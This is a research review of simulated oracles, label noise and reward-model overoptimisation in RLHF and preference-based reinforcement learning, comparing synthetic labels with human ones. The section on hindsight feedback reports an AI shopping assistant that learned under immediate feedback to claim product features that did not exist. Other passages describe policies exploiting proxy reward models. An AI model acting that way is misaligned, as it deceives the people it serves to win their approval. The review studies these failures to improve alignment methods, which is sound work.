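The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment has to be known and fixed, but it does not have to be right, because they were measuring how far the proxy diverges from it under optimisation. The proxy is an imperfect copy of the gold model, just as the reward model in ordinary RLHF is an imperfect copy of the human labellers. Robotics researchers rely on the same argument when they use the standard Walker reward, which gives a full score for walking on one leg.

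Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people want, as when a robot hand learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball. The experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimisation because a gold model's labels match its scores by construction.

The gold model may also be unusually easy to copy. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could make the results misleading. If a proxy shares the gold model's errors, the gold score will not fall when the policy exploits them. Using gold models from different families would help test this, but those models could still share faults that no person has.

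Conclusions about particular behaviours depend more on the gold model's quality. A fall in gold score shows that the policy has moved away from its target, but concluding that the answers have become less truthful requires a gold model that can detect falsehoods, or a separate test such as the questions about non-existent things.

### AlpacaFarm: prompted annotators with added noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the second design. The researchers prompted commercial language models, including GPT-4, to choose the better of two answers. This kind of judge has no explicit reward function, and its choices depend on the model and the prompt, so the researchers had to check them against people's choices.

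Dubois and colleagues first tried GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of three crowd-workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd-worker did (66%). But its answers were far more consistent than people's. To add variety, the researchers created 13 simulated annotators with different models, prompt formats and examples. For training data, they also flipped 25% of the answers at random.

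The table compares the annotators. Variability is how often one annotation differs from the majority of three drawn from the same source.

| Annotator | Agreement with human majority | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single prompt | 65% | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 | 65% | 0.26 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | about 58% (calculated) | 0.43 |
| Crowd-workers | 66% | 0.35 |

The pool cost about $12 per 1,000 comparisons and the noisy version about $6, compared with $300 for crowd-workers.

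The noise was needed to reproduce overoptimisation. With human labels, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell as they scored higher on the learned reward. The noisy pool gave the same pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell, which would have misled researchers into thinking they could safely optimise for much longer. That prompt also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than reinforcement learning with PPO, contrary to the results with people. Dubois and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and found that the random flips accounted for most of the effect.

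Gao and colleagues had seen overoptimisation without any label noise, so noise is not always necessary. Overoptimisation needs an imperfect proxy, and a proxy can be imperfect because its labels are noisy or because it is too small to copy the judge. Many of their 2022 proxies were tiny compared with the gold model, while AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, so a decline under GPT-4's labels might appear only beyond the range AlpacaFarm covered.

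A flip rate of 25% may also be too high. Suppose every annotator in the pool gives the usual answer with the same probability on every pair. A variability of 0.26 then implies a probability of about 80%. Flipping 25% of the answers reduces it to 65%, which predicts a variability of 0.43, the measured value. By the same calculation, flipping about 12% would have matched the human figure of 0.35. This is only a rough guide, because real annotators find some pairs harder than others.

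Realistic noise makes a simulator more useful for research but worse for training models. Dubois and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The rate was 44% for the starting model. Training it with PPO on labels from the noisy pool left the rate at 43%, while labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50% and human labels raised it to 55%.

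### Ensembles with and without label noise

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as the gold model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They made one version of the dataset with every label correct and another with 25% of the labels wrong, then tested whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one.

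Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels. They differed only in the order of the data and in the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

- The mean is the average of the five scores.
- The worst case is the lowest of the five.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance.

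Suppose one answer gets a score of 2 from all five proxies, while another gets 1 from four of them and 8 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.4 against 2, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to exploit the fifth proxy's mistake. Worst-case scoring gives the first answer 2 and the second 1, and uncertainty-weighted scoring with λ = 0.5 gives them 2 and −1.5, so both methods favour the first answer.

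For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not. If Coste and colleagues had tested only perfect labels, they would have missed this weakness of averaging.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. A small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting model prevented the rest, with almost no reduction in gold score. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Testing this with human judges would be impractical, since the largest best-of-n experiment alone involved 12.5 million answers. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100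 graphics processor.

Ensembles may work best when the label errors are random flips. The five proxies can respond differently to isolated errors, so their disagreement is a warning sign. If the labels consistently favoured long answers, all five would probably learn to favour length, and neither the lowest score nor the variance would reveal the problem.

Coste and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because human annotators often disagree about that much, but that level of disagreement implies a lower flip rate. If two annotators each make independent errors with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 25% disagreement implies a flip rate of about 15%. A flip rate of 25% produces 37.5% disagreement, which is near the top of the 25% to 40% range they cite from earlier studies. This calculation also counts every disagreement as an error, though some annotators may have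 different preferences.

Researchers still use the gold-model design. For example, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Coste and colleagues' set-up to look for the point where further best-of-n sampling starts to reduce gold reward.

### Adding flips to existing preference data

Many recent studies replace the gold model with a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They treat its labels as correct, then swap the labels on some pairs at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model. It swaps the labels on 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs and trains every method on the same corrupted data.

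Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied when such noise matters for DPO and two related methods. They prove that accuracy can stay high as the flip rate ε approaches 50% if there is enough data and the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's internal representation. For less concentrated data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 20% to 40% flips requires about nine times as many.

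Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B used statements that did or did not fit a given persona. The model stayed accurate with a higher share of preference labels flipped on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The average representations of matching and non-matching statements were 18.3 apart for the first persona and 5.1 apart for the second. Trends were similar when the noise depended on the reward gap. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two groups more clearly and was also more robust. A flip rate that does no harm with one dataset and model can therefore reduce accuracy with another.

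Reward models can also tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. But test accuracy does not show what happens under optimisation. The proxies of Wang and colleagues illustrate how optimisation can lead a policy to the cases in which a reward model is wrong.

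This protocol is harder to apply if the dataset already contains errors. If 25% of the labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random, 40% end up wrong, because some flips correct existing errors. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic, because earlier work had estimated that 25% to 30% of its labels were noisy.

The noise models also remain simple. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses a single noise rate below one half to represent both cognitive errors and social biases, although a bias would presumably affect some pairs more than others.

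In tasks with checkable answers, researchers can compare simulated errors with real ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and corrected errors they found in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The annotations in these tasks are reference answers, not preferences, so the result does not translate directly into a flip rate for preferences.

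### How noisy are public preference datasets?

*PORT* (2026) repeats an estimate from earlier work that 20% to 40% of the labels in commonly used datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for five datasets, obtained with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

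| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% in the fourth row is a share of single answers from HH-RLHF, each with its own label, so it does not mean that annotators chose the wrong answer in 39% of the dataset's comparisons. The total of 321,600 answers is exactly twice the number of comparisons in the training set, so each comparison presumably supplied one "good" answer and one "bad" one.

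Splitting comparisons in this way can make correct choices look like errors. Suppose annotators always choose the better answer, and a classifier rates an answer as good if its quality is above the median. If the two answers in a pair are independent, both are good in a quarter of pairs and both are bad in another quarter. One of the two labels in each such pair conflicts with the classifier, so a quarter of all labels look wrong. Answers to the same prompt probably tend to be similar in quality, which raises the share. If quality is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.77 between the two answers, the share is 39%.

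Cleanlab is more selective than this imaginary classifier, so the calculation does not estimate HH-RLHF's true error rate. But it shows that a dataset can have a high flag rate even if every comparison is correct. This may also explain part of the contrast in the table, since HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, while the other three datasets have ratings or severity levels for individual answers.

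A low flag rate also doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate. If a language model consistently overrates long answers, a classifier trained on its labels can learn the same bias and fail to flag the errors. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three datasets with low flag rates as reliable ground truth for their experiments with flipped labels.

They report no human check of the flagged samples. Zhu and Kang show why one would be useful. They examined a set of maths answers that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Such mistakes are likely to be more common where the standard is a matter of taste.

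### Feedback before the consequences are known

A person who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has not yet acted on it. This resembles an extreme form of early-weighted myopia, because the feedback leaves out everything that happens after the conversation. Unlike a myopic oracle, however, the person can still guess what will happen, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated customers. In their main setting, a shopping assistant sees a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The customer wants a certain feature but cannot see the table, so they have to ask the assistant. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. Two other settings involved restaurants and university courses.

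The researchers got around the lack of a ground-truth reward by writing a formula for how well the customer did:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If a customer needs an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $800, buying it scores 1 and buying another 8K television for $1,000 scores 0.8. If none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, the best possible score with an honest assistant is 0. If a dishonest assistant sells the customer a television anyway, the score is −1, but the customer may leave the conversation happier.

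Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In the first condition, it judged them immediately. In the second, called partial hindsight, it was first given some information about what would happen after the purchase, such as whether the television had the required resolution. In the third, called oracle hindsight, it was given full information about the outcome. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They used these comparisons to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with PPO and DPO, then tested the trained models on 1,200 further examples.

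Under immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their true score fell. In the shopping task, the true score ended below zero, which means the customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the true score ended above zero. The assistant admitted when no product met the requirement.

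Hindsight helps because it removes the reward for misleading the customer. Under immediate feedback, an exaggerated claim raises the customer's expectations and therefore the rating. With hindsight, the outcome comes from a simulation, which may be inaccurate but does not depend on what the assistant claimed about the product.

The effect also extended beyond shopping. Models trained only on the shopping task with immediate feedback did worse than the original model on tests for untruthful answers, hallucination and other faults, while models trained with hindsight did better.

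Unlike random flips, these errors would not average out with more labels. The customer who judges too early errs in favour of whichever assistant makes the more attractive promises, so more such labels would teach the assistant to promise more.

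## Do results with simulated oracles predict results with people?

Results with simulated oracles predict results with people only roughly. Agents trained on human labels have usually done slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, but they have done much worse on some tasks and better on a few. Most comparisons score both agents on the reward that the oracle uses to choose its answers, which favours the agent trained on the oracle's labels. If people judge behaviour by a different standard, an agent that learns their standard perfectly will still lose points.

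### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that contractors made mistakes, disagreed, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour.

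A few tasks were exceptions. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. In Enduro, agents trained on the score or on synthetic labels rarely discovered how to overtake. People favoured any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

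Each human result came from a single run, so luck may account for some of the differences. The Ant result is also partly due to the instructions, which gave the judges more information about how to solve the task than the oracle got from the reward function.

### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues ran a more systematic test in a 2024 study. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using PEBBLE with the REED method of predicting the next state. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. One set of agents learned from a perfect oracle, and the other learned from the majority answer of 50 people per pair of clips. People could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell. The researchers discarded a pair if most people could not tell.

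The table gives normalised returns, averaged over ten runs, with the crowd's result first and the oracle's second.

| Period | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| All of training | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |
| Separate test after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |

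Agents trained on the crowd's labels and agents trained on the oracle's performed almost equally until the last round of labels. Almost all of the overall gap arose in the remaining 310,000 steps, when neither group received new labels. On the standing task, the oracle's agents improved from 0.60 to 0.96, while the crowd's agents stayed at about 0.6.

The separate test is the cleanest comparison in the study. The agents had not yet received any information about their tasks, so the crowd and the oracle judged identical clips. After 20,000 more steps of training, the crowd's agents scored higher than the oracle's on all three tasks. Each score is a ratio that compares the agent with one trained on the ground-truth reward for just as long. That agent had also barely started training, so a score of 1.01 for running probably means that both agents still ran poorly.

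### Why the lead changed hands

Metcalf and colleagues explain the reversal in two parts. In the first round, the clips showed mostly random movement, and people often called them equal, while the oracle always picked one. The researchers think these weaker preferences helped the reward model, which would fit the B-Pref result in which an oracle that declared ties beat a perfect one on Quadruped. Later, when the clips resembled the target behaviour, people could no longer guide the agent as precisely as the oracle.

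The evidence for the second part is mixed. On walking, the crowd and the oracle agreed less in the last two rounds, but on standing and running they agreed slightly more. People also agreed more with one another as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. According to the paper, this is a sign that the comparisons had become easier.

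Standing had the largest final gap, yet people came to agree with one another most on that task. The study leaves the cause of the late gap open. The crowd did not disagree with the oracle more as training went on, which counts against the explanation that people shared a standard different from the reward, for instance by accepting a posture that earns only 60% of the points for standing.

Agreement with the oracle predicted performance poorly. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The returns of the two sets of agents were closest on running, where the labels matched least often. The oracle never declared a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch, and some of the 42% of running pairs that didn't match may have been ties rather than preferences for the worse clip.

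Selecting pairs by how much the judges agreed did not find the most useful labels either. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random. On walking, the normalised return was 0.56 with the most agreement, 0.49 with the least, and 0.87 with random pairs. Random pairs also gave the highest return on standing, and on running their return was close to that of the pairs with the most agreement. The pairs on which everyone agrees are probably the obvious ones, from which the reward model learns little.

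The study used one robot body and one learning method. Its human labels are majority votes of 50 people, which should be steadier than the answers of the one or two labellers that most projects can afford. The ten runs for each task drew their human labels from a shared pool of 200 pairs per round, so they show less about how results would vary with a different group of people. The simulated oracle was perfect, and none of the studies described in this section compares people with a myopic oracle, whether early-weighted or late-weighted.

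### Swapping the labels on recorded behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so researchers can have people and an oracle judge the same material. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested three methods this way. The paper's own method, DPPO, learns a policy from preferences without a reward model. The other two train a reward model called Preference Transformer and then apply a standard offline algorithm, either IQL or CQL. With human labels on six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2.

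When An and colleagues replaced the human labels with scripted ones, DPPO and the IQL version performed about as well as before, but the CQL version did significantly worse. They show the scripted results only in a chart. A researcher using only scripted labels would still have picked DPPO as the best method, but would have thought the CQL version much worse than it is with human labels. An and colleagues conclude that scripted and human labels should not be treated as interchangeable. The instructions may have contributed to the difference, since people followed a list of desirable behaviours, such as keeping a hopping robot balanced, while the scripted teacher followed the task reward, but this does not explain why only the CQL version did worse.

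A more recent comparison found smaller differences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a method that needs only ten labelled pairs. It uses a pre-trained video model to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones, and copies the preferences from the labelled clips to the unlabelled ones. The human labels for locomotion came from an existing dataset, and four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks. The last column comes from another experiment in the paper, in which the agent received a reward of zero at every step.

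| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

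The two Walker datasets account for the whole difference between the averages. On the other five, human labels averaged 75.6 and scripted labels 75.2.

This test is less demanding than it appears, because an offline agent can do fairly well by imitating its data. On Drawer Open, an agent with no reward succeeded 61% of the time, so quite different labels might have led to similar results. On the Walker medium-expert dataset, the agent trained on human labels did worse than the agent with no reward, which suggests the reward learned from those labels was misleading.

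Scripted labels can also fail. Luu and colleagues report that scripted labels were ineffective on one Hopper dataset, even in large quantities, so they used human labels for that dataset throughout their main tests. They give no figures for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their own benchmark on the same dataset, which scored 91 with what they say were synthetic labels for the extra pairs.

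### The same 300 pairs

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested labels under stronger optimisation. They used the learned reward to plan a simulated robot arm's movements rather than to train a policy. At every step, a planner generates 256 candidate plans by adding random changes to what an imitation policy would do, scores them with the reward model and executes a weighted average. The plans have similar weights when the search is gentle, and the highest-scoring ones get more of the weight as it becomes harder.

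One author labelled 300 pairs of clips of the arm opening a drawer, without seeing the true rewards. That author could not tell the clips apart in 55 pairs, but agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The synthetic teacher, a Boltzmann oracle, agreed with the true ranking on only 86% to 88% of pairs.

Under hard search, the planner did worse with the human labels than with 500 synthetic labels, even though the human labels were more accurate. With the human labels, the drawer never opened, and the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the synthetic labels the drawer opened in 11 of 20 runs, and with the true reward it opened every time. Under the gentlest search, the drawer opened in all 20 runs with the human labels, about as well as with no search.

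Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to the 55 undecided pairs by relabelling the same clips:

| Labels for training | Runs in which the drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| The person's labels on all 300 pairs | 0 of 20 |
| True order on all 300 pairs | 6 of 10 |
| True order, with 55 random pairs removed | 6 of 10 |
| True order, on only the 245 pairs the person decided | none |

The planner needed the order of the close pairs, which can be computed from the true reward but which the person could not see. The number of labels was not the problem, because removing 55 pairs at random made no difference.

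Bakshi and Bose also measured how the true return changes as the search begins to favour high-scoring plans. By this measure, the human labels scored lower than the Boltzmann oracle's labels on the same 300 pairs, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. On a second task, sliding a plate, the human labels did better. Under hard search, 300 human labels gave a return of 1,066, compared with 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs. The two authors, who knew the tasks well, were the only labellers.

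Ties may have helped the crowd in the walking-robot study, but they did harm here, probably because the planner chooses between slight variations of one plan and so relies on the fine distinctions that the person missed. In the first round of the walking-robot study, the close pairs showed two kinds of flailing, and it hardly mattered which ranked higher.

### Do people add up rewards?

All the oracles in these comparisons judge a clip by its return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. It measures this by regret, the amount of reward that the agent's choices gave up:

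regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(final state)]

Here V* is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a state. Perfect play has zero regret. The chance of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, except that a clip is more likely to be preferred when its regret is lower, rather than when its return is higher.

Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for every step until it reaches its destination, so V* is minus the remaining distance. Three clips of two steps each have the same return:

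| Clip | Distance at start | Distance at end | Return | Return + V*(final state) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives towards the goal | 5 | 3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| B: drives away from it | 5 | 7 | −2 | −9 | 4 |
| C: drives away and comes back | 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

A return-based oracle has no preference among the three clips. A regret-based Boltzmann oracle with β = 1 prefers A to B 98% of the time. Clip C shows how regret differs from the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, which adds the expected future reward to the clip's return. An oracle that uses bootstrapped return and expects perfect play afterwards prefers C, because the van ends closer to its goal. A regret-based oracle prefers A, because the van in C started close and wasted its moves.

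When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model uses the average result of each action, so luck in a particular clip does not affect the preference. In the earlier gamble, the safe action gives 0 and the risky action has an even chance of winning or of losing 10. If the win is worth 12, the risky action is better on average, and a regret-based oracle prefers it even in a clip where it loses. If the win is worth 8, the oracle prefers the safe action even to a winning clip. Its error-free answers therefore show which action is best, unlike those of a perfect return-based oracle. The paper proves that this holds generally, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips.

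A regret-based oracle is harder to build than a return-based one, because the program must first work out the best way to act from every state. This is easy in a small grid but takes a lot of computation for a simulated robot. In 100 random grid worlds, learners trained on regret-based answers reached near-optimal behaviour more often than learners trained on return-based ones, at every dataset size. Each learner was given the correct oracle type, so the result shows that regret-based answers were more informative in these grids, but it isn't evidence about how people answer.

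To gather evidence about people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game with rewards in dollars. After they removed those who had misunderstood it, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position had improved more.

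The regret model describes people's answers better than the return model, but neither predicts them well. Their losses correspond to a typical probability of about 57% for a person's actual answer under the regret model and 54% under the return model, compared with 50% for random guessing. (Answers of "same" raise both models' average losses, since neither model can score below 0.69 on them.) With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often, while both models always succeeded with 180 or more. The game also suited the regret model, because players could see the whole map and had practised on it. Someone watching two seconds of a walking robot may have little idea what the best joint movements would be.

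If people don't judge behaviour by adding up rewards, some of their disagreements with a return-based oracle may not be errors. Bakshi and Bose report that public crowd labels match the true ranking on 73% of pairs for a running robot and 64% for a hopping one. Some of the mismatches are ties and some are surely mistakes, but others may be consistent judgements by a different standard. A flip oracle with an error rate of 27% or 36% would reproduce how often people disagree with the true ranking, but not which pairs they disagree on.

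### Training people to match the model

Researchers can also try to make people judge more like a chosen oracle, rather than making the oracle more like people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the same delivery game. They taught everyone the game's rewards, then varied how people learned to judge.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the answers of both groups that saw one moved significantly towards the quantity they were shown. Rewards learned from these answers also led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every dataset size. Real projects cannot use this method, because calculating return or regret requires the reward they are trying to learn.

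In the second experiment, ten people were taught to calculate return themselves and another ten to calculate regret. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group did. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in return led to comparatively poor ones. Getting people to follow a model does not help much if answers that follow it are less informative.

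The effect transferred only partly. People trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Those trained on the return model still followed it more closely than the untrained group did, but those trained on the regret model did not. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the extra work tired them. Rewording the question alone had significant effects for some models in some settings.

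These results show that a realistic oracle is hard to build. The same people, with the same knowledge of the rewards, answer differently depending on the screen and the instructions, so an oracle fitted to human answers is also fitted to the interface used to collect them.

### What judges expect of the agent

The regret model assumes that judges imagine perfect play after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that judges imagine what the particular agent they are judging would do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for an expert driver and worse for a clumsy one.

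In a simple example, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky action leads to a second choice between winning 1 and losing 1. A judge who thinks the agent has a 90% chance of choosing correctly values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. A judge who puts the chance at 40% values it at −0.2 and prefers the safe action. They disagree even though they want the same thing and neither has made a mistake. If the clips stop before the second choice, both have zero return, so a return-based oracle rates them equal.

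Dandekar and colleagues found that simple priming about the agent's ability significantly changed which clips people preferred. An agent's ability changes as it learns, so a person's answers could shift between the first and last rounds of training even if their goals stay the same, and no fixed oracle reproduces that shift.

The judge's belief about the agent's ability also affects how well the agent performs. People who expect too much of a weak agent may teach it to drive along the cliff, and people who expect too little of a good one may teach it to be needlessly cautious. In simulations with belief-based oracles, agents typically performed best when the oracle's belief was closest to a theoretical ideal based on what the agent could achieve after training, and they often did worse when the oracle assumed perfect play.

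### Answers without a preference

Unlike a simulated oracle, whose answers are always based on a reward, a person may have no opinion about a pair. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions even when they have no view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on this research to describe human judgements in RLHF as survey measurements, which may not reflect any stable preference. They cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed a learning system would be trained on those answers.

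The options people are given determine whether random answers enter the data. A person who must choose between two clips will pick one even when guessing, and the label will look like any other. If 30% of answers were random, the data would appear to have a 15% error rate.

Even when people can decline to choose, researchers handle these responses in different ways. Metcalf and colleagues train on "equal" as a tie and discard pairs on which most people could not tell. Bakshi and Bose train on "can't tell" as a tie. "Equal" is a judgement about the clips, while "can't tell" may only mean that the difference wasn't visible in the video. Training on "can't tell" as a tie pushes the two clips' scores together, even if the true gap is large.

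Majority votes can also hide a lack of preference. If 25 of 50 people pick each clip, all of them may be indifferent, or there may be two groups with firm and opposite views. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the cases, because indifferent people would often switch and people with firm views would not. A tie is a fair label if everyone is indifferent, but if there are two opposed groups, no single reward function represents both.

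### Development tool or evidence about people?

The main arguments for oracles are that they cost less than human judges and that some of their results carry over to people. Until the last round of labels, Metcalf and colleagues got nearly the same returns with a free oracle as with a crowd in which 50 people judged each pair. They conclude that synthetic labels are justified for developing methods and testing their components. An oracle is also the only judge whose errors a researcher can turn off, which helps show why a method fails.

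The case for relying on simulated oracles is weaker when the goal is to rank methods. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one method, so they could not check whether an oracle and a crowd would rank methods in the same order. An and colleagues compared three. The same method was best with both the oracle and people, but the gap between the other two changed considerably.

Simulated oracles are even less reliable for predicting how an agent will do with people. Success with an oracle did not guarantee success with human labels on Qbert or the drawer task, and in Enduro human labels worked where synthetic ones did not. Because human labels can do better or worse than an oracle's, researchers cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the oracle's results or multiplying its label count by a constant.

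In the drawer experiments, a proposed safety measure worked less well with a person than with a simulated oracle. Bakshi and Bose designed a rule that limits the planner's search according to how well the reward model ranks 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans. When an oracle supplied the correct order of those pairs, the test showed that the reward model trained on human labels was unreliable, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs. When the person who had labelled the training clips ranked the pairs instead, the test overstated the reward model's reliability, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. That person had called about 70% of the pairs ties, so mostly easy pairs were left to check. After a correction for the ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs.
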